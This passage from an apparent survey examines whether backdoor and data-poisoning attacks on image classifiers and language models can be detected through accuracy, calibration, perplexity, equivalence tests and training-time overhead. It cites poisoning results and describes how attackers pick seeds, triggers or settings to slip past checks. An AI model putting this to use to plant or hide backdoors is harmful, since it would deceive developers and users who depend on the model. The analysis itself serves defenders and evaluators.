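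Measuring how often a corrupted model disagrees with a clean one requires a clean counterpart, and preferably two trained with different seeds, because clean models also disagree with each other and the tester needs to know how often. If two clean models disagree on 6% of inputs, a corrupted model that disagrees with each of them on 6% is unremarkable, but one that disagrees on 9% needs an explanation. Even then, the test detects only a backdoor's side effects on ordinary inputs, so it misses a backdoor that changes nothing without its trigger.

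### The same answers with different confidence

A model's confidence can change even where its answers don't. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, testers sort the test inputs into groups by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of inputs in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

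A perfectly calibrated classifier has a calibration error of zero. The error is always at least the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence, so those two numbers are enough for a first check. Suppose a clean network is right on 96% of images with an average confidence of 95%, and a corrupted one is right on 94.5% with an average confidence of 72%. Their accuracies differ by 1.5 points, but the corrupted network's calibration error is at least 22.5 points, while the clean network's could be as low as one point.

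The iris attack, which lowered confidence sharply at its strongest settings, probably affected calibration. Al-qudah and colleagues had the probabilities and labels needed to measure this but did not report it. A tester who has labelled data can measure calibration without a clean twin, but the result is harder to interpret alone because clean networks are often poorly calibrated, usually by being too confident. An attack that lowers the confidence of such a network could improve its calibration. With a twin, the tester can compare the two models' calibration errors, and an unexpected improvement also counts as a difference.

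### Language models: perplexity

For a language model, parity usually means similar perplexity or similar benchmark scores. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts real text. The model reads the text token by token and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next received the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n]

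A model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, made the comparison with carefully matched pairs. The clean and the poisoned model in each pair had the same architecture, the same amount of training text and the same training schedule, and the researchers tested both on the same clean text at the same point in training. They measured the relative increase in perplexity:

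Δ = perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model − 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 12.0 and the poisoned one 12.3, the relative increase, Δ, is 2.5%. Halder and colleagues were interested in general damage to the model rather than backdoors, so they used more poison than most attack studies do.

Their theory helps explain why a small amount of poison barely affects clean scores. Training ideally ends at a minimum of the loss on clean data, where the loss is nearly flat, like the bottom of a bowl. Poisoning a share ε of the data moves the weights away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, but it raises the clean loss only in proportion to ε², so a tenth as much poison would raise the clean loss by a hundredth as much.

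In the models that Halder and colleagues trained, the increase in perplexity followed a power law in the amount of poison, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, but the exponent a was not a whole number. They show that a can fall below 2 if part of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples, because the smooth-bowl argument then breaks down. The exponent matters when extrapolating from heavy to light poisoning, because cutting the poison tenfold cuts the damage a hundredfold if a is 2, but only about threefold if a is 0.5. At a fixed stage of training, both C and a grew with model size, so a measurement on a small model may not hold for a large one.

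Perplexity also serves as a measure of an attack's success, which can confuse readers who compare papers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor that made language models produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured the perplexity of the generated text and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. All 72 models were poisoned, so this experiment compared each model's text with and without the trigger, which shows how selective the backdoor was but not how well a clean model would have written.

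### Language models: benchmark scores

Souly and colleagues compared a corrupted model with a clean one using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published intermediate versions and the training procedure. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model after 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps, gave it five steps of poisoned data and then trained it on clean data for the remaining 995 steps. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. On eight benchmarks, the corrupted model's accuracy ranged from 1.0 point below the clean model's to 0.6 points above it, with no consistent direction.

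The largest of these differences, on the logical reasoning test LogiQA, is smaller than the difference between two measurements of the clean model. The published score was 21.5%, and Souly and colleagues measured 23.0% when they repeated the test. So the benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. But the two models shared more than 99% of their training, which makes close scores likely. The result is good evidence about a brief attack late in training, but weaker evidence about poison spread throughout training.

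Hu and colleagues spread their poison throughout pretraining. The benchmark average of their poisoned models stayed within one point of the clean model's at all three sizes they trained. After post-training, they also tested the models on ordinary command-line tasks. The largest poisoned models got the first token of the command right in 67.2% of cases and the whole command in 11.5%, while the clean model managed 64.6% and 11.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a test of capability on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor. This is true for a customer who checks only for a drop in performance, but the poisoned models' 2.6-point lead on the first token is also a difference. That lead rests on a single clean run, however.

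A benchmark can show a loss only if the clean model does better than chance, because a model that is already guessing can't get much worse. One of the five benchmarks in Hu and colleagues' average is WinoGrande, which offers two answers per question, and they note that scores on it were close to chance at these model sizes. LogiQA offers four answers, so the Pythia models' scores of 22% and 23% are also no better than guessing. Including such tests makes the average difference look smaller.

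### What counts as the clean model

The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team corrupted as little as 0.001% of a language model's training data with medical misinformation, and standard benchmarks did not detect the corruption, according to NYU Langone, a New York health system. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, report detailed scores for clean and poisoned models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o separately for three tasks: advising on vaccination, prescribing drugs and recommending diagnostic tests. For each task they trained one version on clean data and one on poisoned data, then tested all six on three sets of medical questions.

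| Task (clean → poisoned) | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe the performance as similar, but the nine differences range from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.7, and only two are smaller than one point. The vaccination model scored lower than the clean model on all three benchmarks. Its loss of 3.7 points on MedMCQA is large compared with the standard error of about 0.7 points for each score. A tester who had the clean version would have had some reason to look more closely, but one who only required a score of, say, 60% would have accepted every model in the table.

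An important strength of the design is that the baseline received the same kind of fine-tuning with clean data. The experiments on other models show how much this matters. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, originally recommended vaccination for 8.0% of patients. Fine-tuning on clean data raised this to 86.6%, and fine-tuning on poisoned data lowered it to 2.5%. The poisoned model's rate was therefore only 5.5 points below the original model's, but 84 points below that of the model fine-tuned on clean data.

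Sun and colleagues used the original models as their baseline, although their definition of a successful attack requires quality comparable to that of a model trained on clean data alone. Their differences of up to 3.4 points therefore include any effect of training on the 1,000 ordinary examples. The training method affected the results. Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, lost 2.4 points on a benchmark of everyday reasoning when training changed only a small set of added weights, but gained 0.2 points when it changed all the weights. Sun and colleagues also write that the poisoned models stayed within one percentage point of the originals, but this is true only of the average, since 15 of the 36 differences are larger.

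### Testing for the behaviour itself

Benchmarks of general ability may miss the behavior that an attack changes. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports on models that learned social biases from harmless-looking training text. Their scores on school mathematics, science questions and short programming tasks typically stayed within 0.1 points of the baseline. The researchers also asked open-ended questions and had another language model judge the answers. In the most extreme case, a stereotype about laziness and social class, the share of biased answers rose by 61.6 points from a baseline of 18.8%. The vaccination model's benchmark scores fell by two to four points, but it recommended vaccination for only 20.4% of patients, compared with 99.5% for its clean twin.

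These behaviours appear without a secret trigger, so a tester who thinks of the right question can find them. Sun and colleagues looked for a subtler sign, which they call spillover, by counting how often the planted word appeared in answers to unrelated tasks. The original models never used the word in those tasks, while the corrupted models used it in 0.47% of answers on average and 6.6% in the worst configuration. At the average rate, the word would appear in two or three answers out of 500, and only someone who already knew the word would notice it.

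Souly and colleagues ran a similar test on backdoors, using phrases that resembled the trigger. These should not activate an ideal backdoor. In Pythia, ordinary prompts without a trigger never activated the backdoor, but the lookalike phrases sometimes did soon after poisoning. Further training on clean data largely eliminated these false activations, while the backdoor itself faded only slowly. Such a test is therefore less likely to detect a backdoor when the attacker poisons the data early in training.

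## How small must the performance gap be to count as no gap?

Researchers who propose attacks do not agree on how much clean accuracy an attack may cost before it stops being stealthy. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, put backdoors into networks that classify time series, such as heartbeat recordings. They write that clean accuracy "only decreases by 7.9%" on average, from 81.8% to 73.9%. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, attack image classifiers by changing labels and leaving the images alone. They call a drop of up to 1% negligible and a drop of over 8% "conspicuous". Their own attack costs 0.6 points on average, and they contrast this with 8.6 points for a rival method. (The rival poisoned 10% of the data and they poisoned 0.5%. In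 this kind of attack, they explain, the loss grows with the share of poisoned data.)

Other recent limits fall in between. Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, count an attack as stealthy if clean accuracy drops by less than 5%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) instead uses 5% as the most accuracy a defender would give up to remove a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) sets no limit but describes a score of 95.5% on a dataset of house numbers as close to the clean score of 96.9%.

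How much a gap matters also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. The 1.4-point loss on house numbers raises the number of mistakes per hundred images from 3.1 to 4.5, an increase of 45%. Dong and colleagues' 7.9-point loss raises it from 18.2 to 26.1, an increase of 43%. Measured by the percentage increase in mistakes, the two attacks do about equal damage, although the second gap is more than five times as large as the first.

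Some of this spread remains even when the experimental set-up is the same. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten backdoor attacks under one protocol on four image datasets. The corrupted models ranged from 8.6 points below the clean model to 1.4 points above it. An attack called DFBA lowered the score by 0.1 points on one dataset and 3.3 on another, so it would pass or fail a one-point limit depending on the dataset. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, 12 of the 19 corrupted models scored higher than the clean one. Backdoors are not known to improve classifiers, so the single clean model probably happened to score low.

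### How much scores vary by chance

A test set is a sample, and a model's score on it differs somewhat from the accuracy the model would show on unlimited data of the same kind. If that true accuracy is p and the test set has n randomly drawn images, the typical size of the error is the standard error:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

The test set in the iris study has 4,800 images. At an assumed accuracy of 95%, the standard error of a model's score is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 4,800), or about 0.3 points. If two models are each tested on a separate set of this size, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 0.44 points. The measured gap falls within 1.96 standard errors (about 0.9 points) of the true gap 95% of the time, so the scores of two equally good models could easily differ by half a point.

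Small test sets make this much worse. On BirdChicken, one of Dong and colleagues' datasets, every accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which fits a test set of only 20 examples. With 20 examples, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 6.7 points, so a loss of 7.9 points on that dataset alone would be weak evidence of a real drop.

The random seed also causes variation. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a network 500 times on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, changing only the seed. Scores around 90.5% were as common as scores around 91.0%, so a half-point gap between a clean and a corrupted model could come from the seed alone.

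Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment with 60,000 runs of the same training program. The scores had a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To find out whether the lucky runs were better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that the true accuracy of these models varied by 0.03 points from run to run. Models trained with different seeds get different images wrong, and the test set happens to contain more of those images for some models than for others. For a fully trained network, most of the variation in scores between seeds comes from this chance effect of which images are in the test set.

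This does not hold for all training. When Jordan stopped after 4 epochs instead of 64, scores varied by 0.56 points, and nearly all of that was real variation in quality. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) measured the variation in two public collections of models that other researchers had trained repeatedly. BERT, which appears in several rows of the table, is a Google language model that developers fine-tune for specific tasks.

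| Training task | Runs | Standard deviation between runs | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.15 points | Jordan |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 points | Jordan |
| CIFAR-10, small network with 49% accuracy | 1,000 | 1.36 points | Knopov and Shvai |
| BERT-base, recognising paraphrases | 1,000 | 0.80 points | Jordan |
| BERT-large, recognising paraphrases | 1,000 | 2.24 points | Jordan |
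| BERT-base, inference between sentences (MNLI, 9,815 test examples) | 25 | 0.21 points | Knopov and Shvai |
| BERT-base, inference between sentences (RTE, 277 test examples) | 25 | 6.1 points | Knopov and Shvai |

The largest figure is about 40 times the smallest, so researchers have to measure the variation on their own task by training several clean models. Some attack papers repeat their runs. *Dark Distillation* (2025), for instance, reports averages and standard deviations over ten seeds.

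### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Researchers often use a significance test to account for chance. The test estimates how often two equally accurate models would show a gap at least as large as the measured one. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, researchers call the gap significant. A gap that is not significant could be due to chance, but it could also be due to a real loss.

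Suppose a clean model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and a corrupted model classifies 88 of another 100 correctly. The standard error of the gap is 3.9 points, so the seven-point loss is not significant. With 10,000 images each, the same loss would be highly significant. This gives researchers who want to report "no significant difference" a bad incentive to use a small test set.

Before running an equivalence test, the researcher fixes an equivalence margin, the size a gap must stay below to count as no gap. Unlike an ordinary test, which starts by assuming no gap, an equivalence test assumes that the true gap is at least as large as the margin. The researcher may claim equivalence only if the data contradict this. Drug regulators have long faced the same problem of establishing similarity, because the maker of a generic drug must show that it acts like the original. The standard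 procedure is called "two one-sided tests". One test must rule out that the corrupted model is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. If each test allows a 5% risk of error, both succeed only when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

Take the clean network that Cinà and colleagues used as a baseline for sponge poisoning on CIFAR-10. It scored 92.3% on 10,000 test images.

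1. The standard error of one score is √(0.923 × 0.077 ÷ 10,000), or 0.27 points.
2. For the gap between two such scores on separate images, it is √2 × 0.27, or 0.38 points.
3. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.38, or 0.62 points, to either side of the measured gap.
4. With a margin of one point, the measured gap must therefore be smaller than 1 − 0.62, or about 0.4 points.

No result could pass with a margin of half a point, because even two identical scores would give an interval from −0.62 to +0.62, which is wider than the margin.

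Cinà and colleagues report 91.4% for a network trained with 5% of its weight updates tampered with, and 91.6% for one with 15% tampered with. By the same calculation, the 0.9-point loss at 5% is significant and the 0.7-point loss at 15% is not. Judging by significance alone, a reader would conclude that only the milder tampering reduced performance. But the 90% intervals for the two losses are similar, at about 0.3 to 1.5 points and 0.1 to 1.3 points. Both extend above one point, so neither network is equivalent to the clean one within that margin.

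The same test also rejects large gains. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, one sponge attack raised accuracy from 76.2% to 79.3%, far outside a one-point margin. A customer who objects only to low scores needs to run only the half of the test that rules out a loss.

### How many training runs?

These calculations compare two particular models. The claim that an attack does not affect accuracy is broader, because it concerns every model that the attack might produce. To support it, a researcher has to treat each training run as one observation. Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs needed on each side, clean and corrupted, when all models take the same test:

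runs ≥ 2 × s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ m²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and m is the margin. The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence at 5%, and the 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero. For the small CIFAR-10 network in the table and a margin of one point, the formula gives 33 clean and 33 corrupted models, after a correction for small samples. For the RTE task it gives 636 of each, which is too many to be practical. For Jordan's fully trained networks it gives less than one, but Knopov and Shvai advise at least five runs because the approximation is unreliable below that.

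All these numbers apply only if the attack does not reduce performance. If the true drop is half the margin, the researcher needs nearly three times as many runs for the same chance of passing, because the interval must be narrower to fit within the margin.

Two or three runs are rarely enough to show equivalence. In one of Knopov and Shvai's examples, ten models trained with one optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and ten trained with another passed as equivalent within one point. They found that if only two matched pairs had been picked from the ten, at most 4% of the possible choices would have passed.

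### Testing both models on the same images

A tester normally gives both models the same images, and this makes the comparison sharper. The gap depends only on the images that exactly one model gets right, so the others add no noise. If b of the n images are right only for the clean model and c only for the corrupted one, then

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) ÷ n

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares two models by counting the images that only one of them classifies correctly. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, one model alone is right on 400 and the other alone is right on 370. The accuracy gap is 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.28 points. The standard error would be 0.38 points if the models had been tested on different images.

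The benefit depends on how alike the models are. Jordan cites earlier work which found that two separately trained networks disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong, or about 7.7% for networks with 92.3% accuracy, as in the example. An attacker who slightly alters a finished clean model may produce one that disagrees with it much less often. The table compares these cases, assuming 2% disagreement for the altered model. The last two columns use the constants from the formula for runs, which give an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero.

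| Comparison | Images that only one model gets right | Largest gap that passes a 1-point margin on 10,000 images | Images needed for ±1 point | Images needed for ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different images for each model | Not applicable | 0.38 points | 12,200 | 48,700 |
| Same images, models trained separately | 7.7% | 0.54 points | 6,600 | 26,400 |
| Same images, one model derived from the other | 2% | 0.77 points | 1,700 | 6,900 |

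Halving the margin quadruples the number of test images needed. The usual 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are enough to show equivalence within half a percentage point only if the two models are very similar.

A paired test can help even more with language models, whose benchmark scores are often far from 100%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models with versions modified to run more efficiently. In a typical case, both versions answer about half the questions correctly, and on about 10% of questions exactly one of them is right. Treating the two scores as independent then makes the standard error of their difference about 2.2 times too large. With the paired test, Kübler and colleagues could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real damage. The test might therefore detect an attack whose effect on performance falls within the usual error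 bars.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies paired equivalence testing to a similar claim, that a compressed language model is as good as the original. (Singh's tables of required test sizes use a smaller constant, which by Knopov and Shvai's formula gives about a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%.) Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons with answers to individual questions available. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Researchers need the individual answers to run a paired test, so they cannot run one from a paper that reports only the two accuracies.

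### Who chooses the margin, and when?

An equivalence test with a wide margin can count a large difference as no difference. *Cough Classification using Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared two kinds of model that identify illnesses from coughs. Their average accuracies were 73.2% and 79.7%, a gap of six or seven more wrong diagnoses per hundred, which would matter to most patients. The two kinds still counted as equivalent because the margin was 15 points.

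*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a better approach. The study used a margin of three points to compare two networks that classify images of the digestive tract. It fixed the margin before the main analysis and justified it by the intended use, in which a doctor reviews every answer. It also reports the smallest margin at which the networks would have passed, so readers can apply their own stricter standard. For the sponge-poisoned network with 91.6% accuracy, that margin would be about 1.3 points.

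Researchers seem rarely to set a numerical margin in advance. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model matches its original, taken from papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and found none with a margin stated beforehand. Attack papers have the same weakness when they call a gap "close" or "negligible" after seeing it. Kaur and colleagues do justify their 5% limit, on the grounds that it exceeds the 2 to 3% by which accuracy fluctuates anyway. But a limit based on noise grows as the experiment gets noisier, so poor measurement makes the attack look stealthier. A margin based on how large a performance drop would lead a customer to reject or investigate the model avoids this problem.

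### Favourable settings

Researchers usually try several versions of an attack and report the one that worked best. If they choose it partly for its small loss of accuracy, the reported loss will tend to be too small. Suppose ten versions each truly reduce accuracy by one point, and each measurement has independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The smallest measured loss will then average about 0.54 points, roughly half the true loss.

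The 7.9-point average drop in accuracy that Dong and colleagues report is for the best of five triggers. With the other four, the average drop was 14.7 to 18.3 points. Reporting the best trigger is fair because an attacker can choose it, but "only 7.9%" describes that trigger, not the attack in general. That trigger's advantage over the others is far larger than chance would explain, but its results were sometimes very uneven. One network's accuracy on the TwoPatterns dataset fell from 100% to 25.9% with all five triggers.

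Cinà and colleagues tuned two settings of their sponge attack to get the highest energy use "while keeping the accuracy close to the clean one". They tuned them on 100 validation images, on which an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of 2.7 points, and then reported accuracy on the full test set. Separating the two steps is right because luck on the validation images does not carry over to new ones. They add that larger validation sets gave the same results. The test scores show only that an attacker can find settings with a small loss of accuracy, not that the loss is small at most settings.

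The choice of when to stop training can also make an attack look more successful. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack whose success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two epochs and returned to 100% two epochs later. A researcher who stopped at the right epoch would have reported a success rate of 100%. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by always using the last epoch. Using too few random seeds can also mislead. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of defences against backdoors, two methods appeared to have a large and significant difference on one dataset with three seeds, but the difference disappeared with six.

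The remedy is to choose the settings first, then measure the gap once more with new seeds and with test data that wasn't used to choose them. Knopov and Shvai recommend the same for equivalence tests, using a few pilot runs to estimate the variation and fresh runs for the test.

A customer's private test data has this effect automatically. An attacker could train a hundred models with the same backdoor, each from a different random seed, and deliver the one that scores highest on a public benchmark. For well-trained networks like Jordan's, that model would score barely higher than the others on the customer's images.

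### Many runs or one model

A researcher can train many models, but a victim typically receives only one, so they can reach different conclusions about the same attack and both be right.

Suppose an attack lowers a model's average score by 0.2 points on a task where scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 points between seeds, as in Jordan's experiment. A researcher who trains 20 clean and 20 corrupted models can measure the average gap with a standard error of about 0.05 points, so the loss is clear. If a customer has only one suspect model and one clean model, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and the corrupted model will score higher about one time in six. If the customer investigates only when the suspect model falls short by more than 0.35 points, which would happen with 5% of clean models, they will catch this attack about one time in four.

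"The attack does not reduce accuracy" and "a customer would not notice the reduction" thus need different evidence. The first claim requires an equivalence test over many runs. The second requires comparing the reduction with the variation the customer would see between clean models, which can be large on an unstable task. With BERT-large on paraphrases, for example, two clean models typically differ by about three points, so even a five-point drop in a single model would not be clear evidence of an attack.

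Some victims can detect smaller losses by averaging over many tests. Kaur and colleagues study federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data and a central server combines their updates. In their experiments, one of four organisations was malicious, and the server held a test set. When that organisation attacked only intermittently, clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points under the standard way of combining updates, which is less than the normal fluctuation between rounds. But the server can test the model after each of 1,000 rounds. If the rounds varied independently, averaging over 25 of them would reduce a fluctuation of 2.5 points to 0.5, and a lasting drop of 1.7 points would be noticeable. In practice, successive rounds resemble each other and the model is still improving, so the server would need more than 25 rounds. A customer who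 receives a retrained model from the same supplier every month can also average over deliveries, and a loss too small to see in one model may become visible after a year.

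## How much training time does an attack add, and would anyone notice?

An attack that leaves a model's accuracy unchanged may still make training take longer. In the iris study, Al-qudah and colleagues measured this added time as the Training Time Difference (TTD).

A customer who outsources training sees at most the delivery date. Developers who unknowingly train on poisoned data can see how long training takes, but poisoned data barely changes it. Comparing training times is therefore most useful against attacks that run extra computation on the victim's own machines, for instance through tampered code.

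### Where the added time comes from

Training on a poisoned example takes as much computation as training on a clean one of the same size, so replacing examples before training adds almost no time. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that locate objects in pictures, timed 50 epochs of training. The clean run took 3,868 seconds. The poisoned runs took 3,876 seconds (0.2% longer) when the attacker's target was "person" and 3,894 seconds (0.7% longer) when it was "motorbike". The times of the two poisoned runs differ by more than those of the clean run and the faster poisoned run, so much of the gap may be ordinary variation.

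Adding 5% more examples adds 5% more batches to each epoch and lengthens it in proportion. Developers of language models usually fix the total amount of training text in advance, so poisoned documents displace clean ones and add no time. Even if the poisoned documents were added to that total, the 0.00016% share that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models would lengthen a thirty-day run by only about four seconds.

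Tampered code can add much more, because it can make the program do extra calculations for every batch. An attack can also add whole epochs if it makes the model learn more slowly and the developer trains until the model reaches a target accuracy. A researcher who trains for a fixed number of epochs will not see this increase. But the number of epochs needed also varies between runs without an attack. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard test of training speed, reports that runs with identical settings needed different numbers of epochs to reach the same target. For its task of learning the board game Go, the number varied considerably even when the seed was the same.

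Some papers instead report the attacker's preparation time, which the victim never sees. *Checkerboard* (2026), which plants backdoors through poisoned images, measures the time needed to produce the poisoned training set, including training any auxiliary models, but not the time needed to train the victim's model.

The distinction is less obvious when the attacker does the training. *BadTime* (2025) puts backdoors in models that forecast quantities such as electricity use. Preparation takes about 1.3 seconds, and most of the added work happens during training, when the attack refines its trigger. The paper treats the added time as harmless to the attacker because it is "paid offline by the attacker who performs the outsourced training". This reasoning holds as long as the customer sees only the finished model. If the same code ran on the customer's machines, the customer could measure the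 delay.

### Counting the extra passes

As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The forward pass multiplies each layer's inputs by its weights. The backward pass needs two multiplications of about that size, one to compute the gradient for the weights and one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes 1 + 2 = 3 units.

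The code attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov runs one extra forward pass on each affected batch, using inputs that contain the trigger. It also runs two extra backward passes to work out how much weight to give the ordinary task and the backdoor. An affected step therefore costs

3 + 1 + (2 × 2) = 8 units

which is 2.7 times as much as an ordinary step. If the attack has a further objective, such as evading a particular defence, it needs another forward and another backward pass, and the cost rises to 11 units. The attack can also save time by reusing weights it has already worked out. By Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's count, this leaves only the extra forward pass, or 4 units in all.

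These counts are probably somewhat low, because the training program's ordinary backward pass has to cover both forward passes instead of one. That would add about 2 units in each two-objective case.

The average overhead depends on how many steps the attack affects. If it affects a share q of them, and each affected step costs 5 extra units on top of the usual 3, then

average overhead = q × 5 ÷ 3

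| Steps affected | Average overhead | Length of a run that normally takes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 167% | 26 hours 40 minutes |
| One in three | 56% | 15 hours 33 minutes |
| One in ten | 17% | 11 hours 40 minutes |
| One in a hundred | 1.7% | 10 hours 10 minutes |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the overhead by attacking during only part of training. When they trained an object-recognition model from scratch for 90 epochs, the attack started once the loss fell below a set value. This happened after the second planned cut in the learning rate, so the attack was active for roughly the last third of training. They also wrote a version that starts automatically when the loss curve flattens.

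For the film-review model, they tested what they call a constrained attack, which affects 10% of the batches and replaces half the inputs in each with inputs that contain the trigger. They measured time and memory on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 12 gigabytes of memory. The basic attack increased both. Memory use rises because each forward pass stores intermediate results that the backward pass will need. The constrained attack "significantly" reduced the overhead. They show the amounts in a chart but do not state a percentage.

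They made these measurements with Weights & Biases, a commercial service that developers use to log training runs. A victim who uses such a service would have the same figures on record.

Cinà and colleagues describe the cost of sponge poisoning in a way that hides this kind of overhead. They give its order of complexity, which describes how the cost grows with the size of the problem and ignores constant factors. Training has complexity

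O(N × s × d × m)

with or without the attack, where N is the number of epochs, s the number of training examples, d the size of an example and m the number of weights in the model. The claim is correct, but it would also be correct if the attack doubled the training time, because a factor of two does not change the order.

The attack algorithm runs a second forward and backward pass for every affected example. In the experiments, the attacker controlled 5% or 15% of the examples. If the second pair of passes takes as long as the first, training takes 5% or 15% longer. It would take twice as long if the attacker controlled all the examples. Someone who rents GPUs by the hour pays for this constant-factor increase.

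### Seconds and percentages

The largest TTD in the iris study was 63 seconds, which is 10.5% of a ten-minute run but only 0.07% of a day-long run. Someone waiting for a run to finish may notice the extra seconds, but an engineer checking whether a program is unusually slow needs the percentage.

The number of seconds an attack adds also depends on the length of the run. The iris attack can run after every epoch, adding time each round. If nine rounds added 63 seconds to ten epochs, 99 rounds would add nearly twelve minutes to a hundred epochs, while the percentage increase in training time would stay about the same. BadTime's 1.3 seconds of preparation happen only once, so they become less noticeable as the run gets longer.

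*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* reports that its attack increased training time by 13.8% and GPU memory use by 0.55%, and it describes both increases as stealthy. The memory increase is small even compared with DETOUR, which worked through the data but still used up to 3.6% more GPU memory. The time increase is harder to judge without knowing how much training time varies without an attack.

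### How much honest runs vary

GPUs of the same model do not all run at the same speed. Because of small differences in manufacturing, some chips draw more power than others at the same clock speed, and each chip slows its clock when it reaches its power limit. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured this on five large clusters, each built from a single GPU model. They ran a matrix multiplication on every cluster, and on one, Longhorn in Texas, they also trained an image-recognition network (ResNet-50) and a language model (BERT).

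Researchers have since repeated such measurements on other hardware. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed the same calculations on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres. *GEM* (2026) compared three types of AI chip running language models.

Large jobs also depend on the network between machines, which other users' jobs can slow down. In *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2026) ran identical 64-machine jobs repeatedly over four months on the US supercomputers Perlmutter and Frontier. *Should I Run My Cloud Benchmark on Black Friday?* (2025) reports more than a thousand runs of a software benchmark on shared cloud machines, but the benchmark does not train a model.

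| What changed between runs | Task | Variation | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same GPU) | Matrix multiplication | 0.12% to 6.06%, depending on the cluster | Sinha and colleagues |
| Nothing (same GPU) | Matrix multiplication | 0.98% to 6.46% | Golden and colleagues |
| GPU | Matrix multiplication | 1.64% to 14.04% | Golden and colleagues |
| Chip | Running language models | 1.44% (Amazon Trainium) to 15.86% (NVIDIA L40) | *GEM* |
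| GPU | Training ResNet-50 on one GPU | 14% | Sinha and colleagues |
| Group of four GPUs | Training ResNet-50 | 22% | Sinha and colleagues |
| Group of four GPUs | Training BERT | 8% | Sinha and colleagues |
| Date and machines | Training a GPT-style model, Perlmutter | Up to 1.4 times the fastest run | Wei and colleagues |
| Date and machines | Training a climate-image model, Frontier | Up to 2.6 times the fastest run | Wei and colleagues |
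| Time on shared cloud machines | Software benchmark | Standard deviation of 3.69% | *Should I Run My Cloud Benchmark on Black Friday?* |

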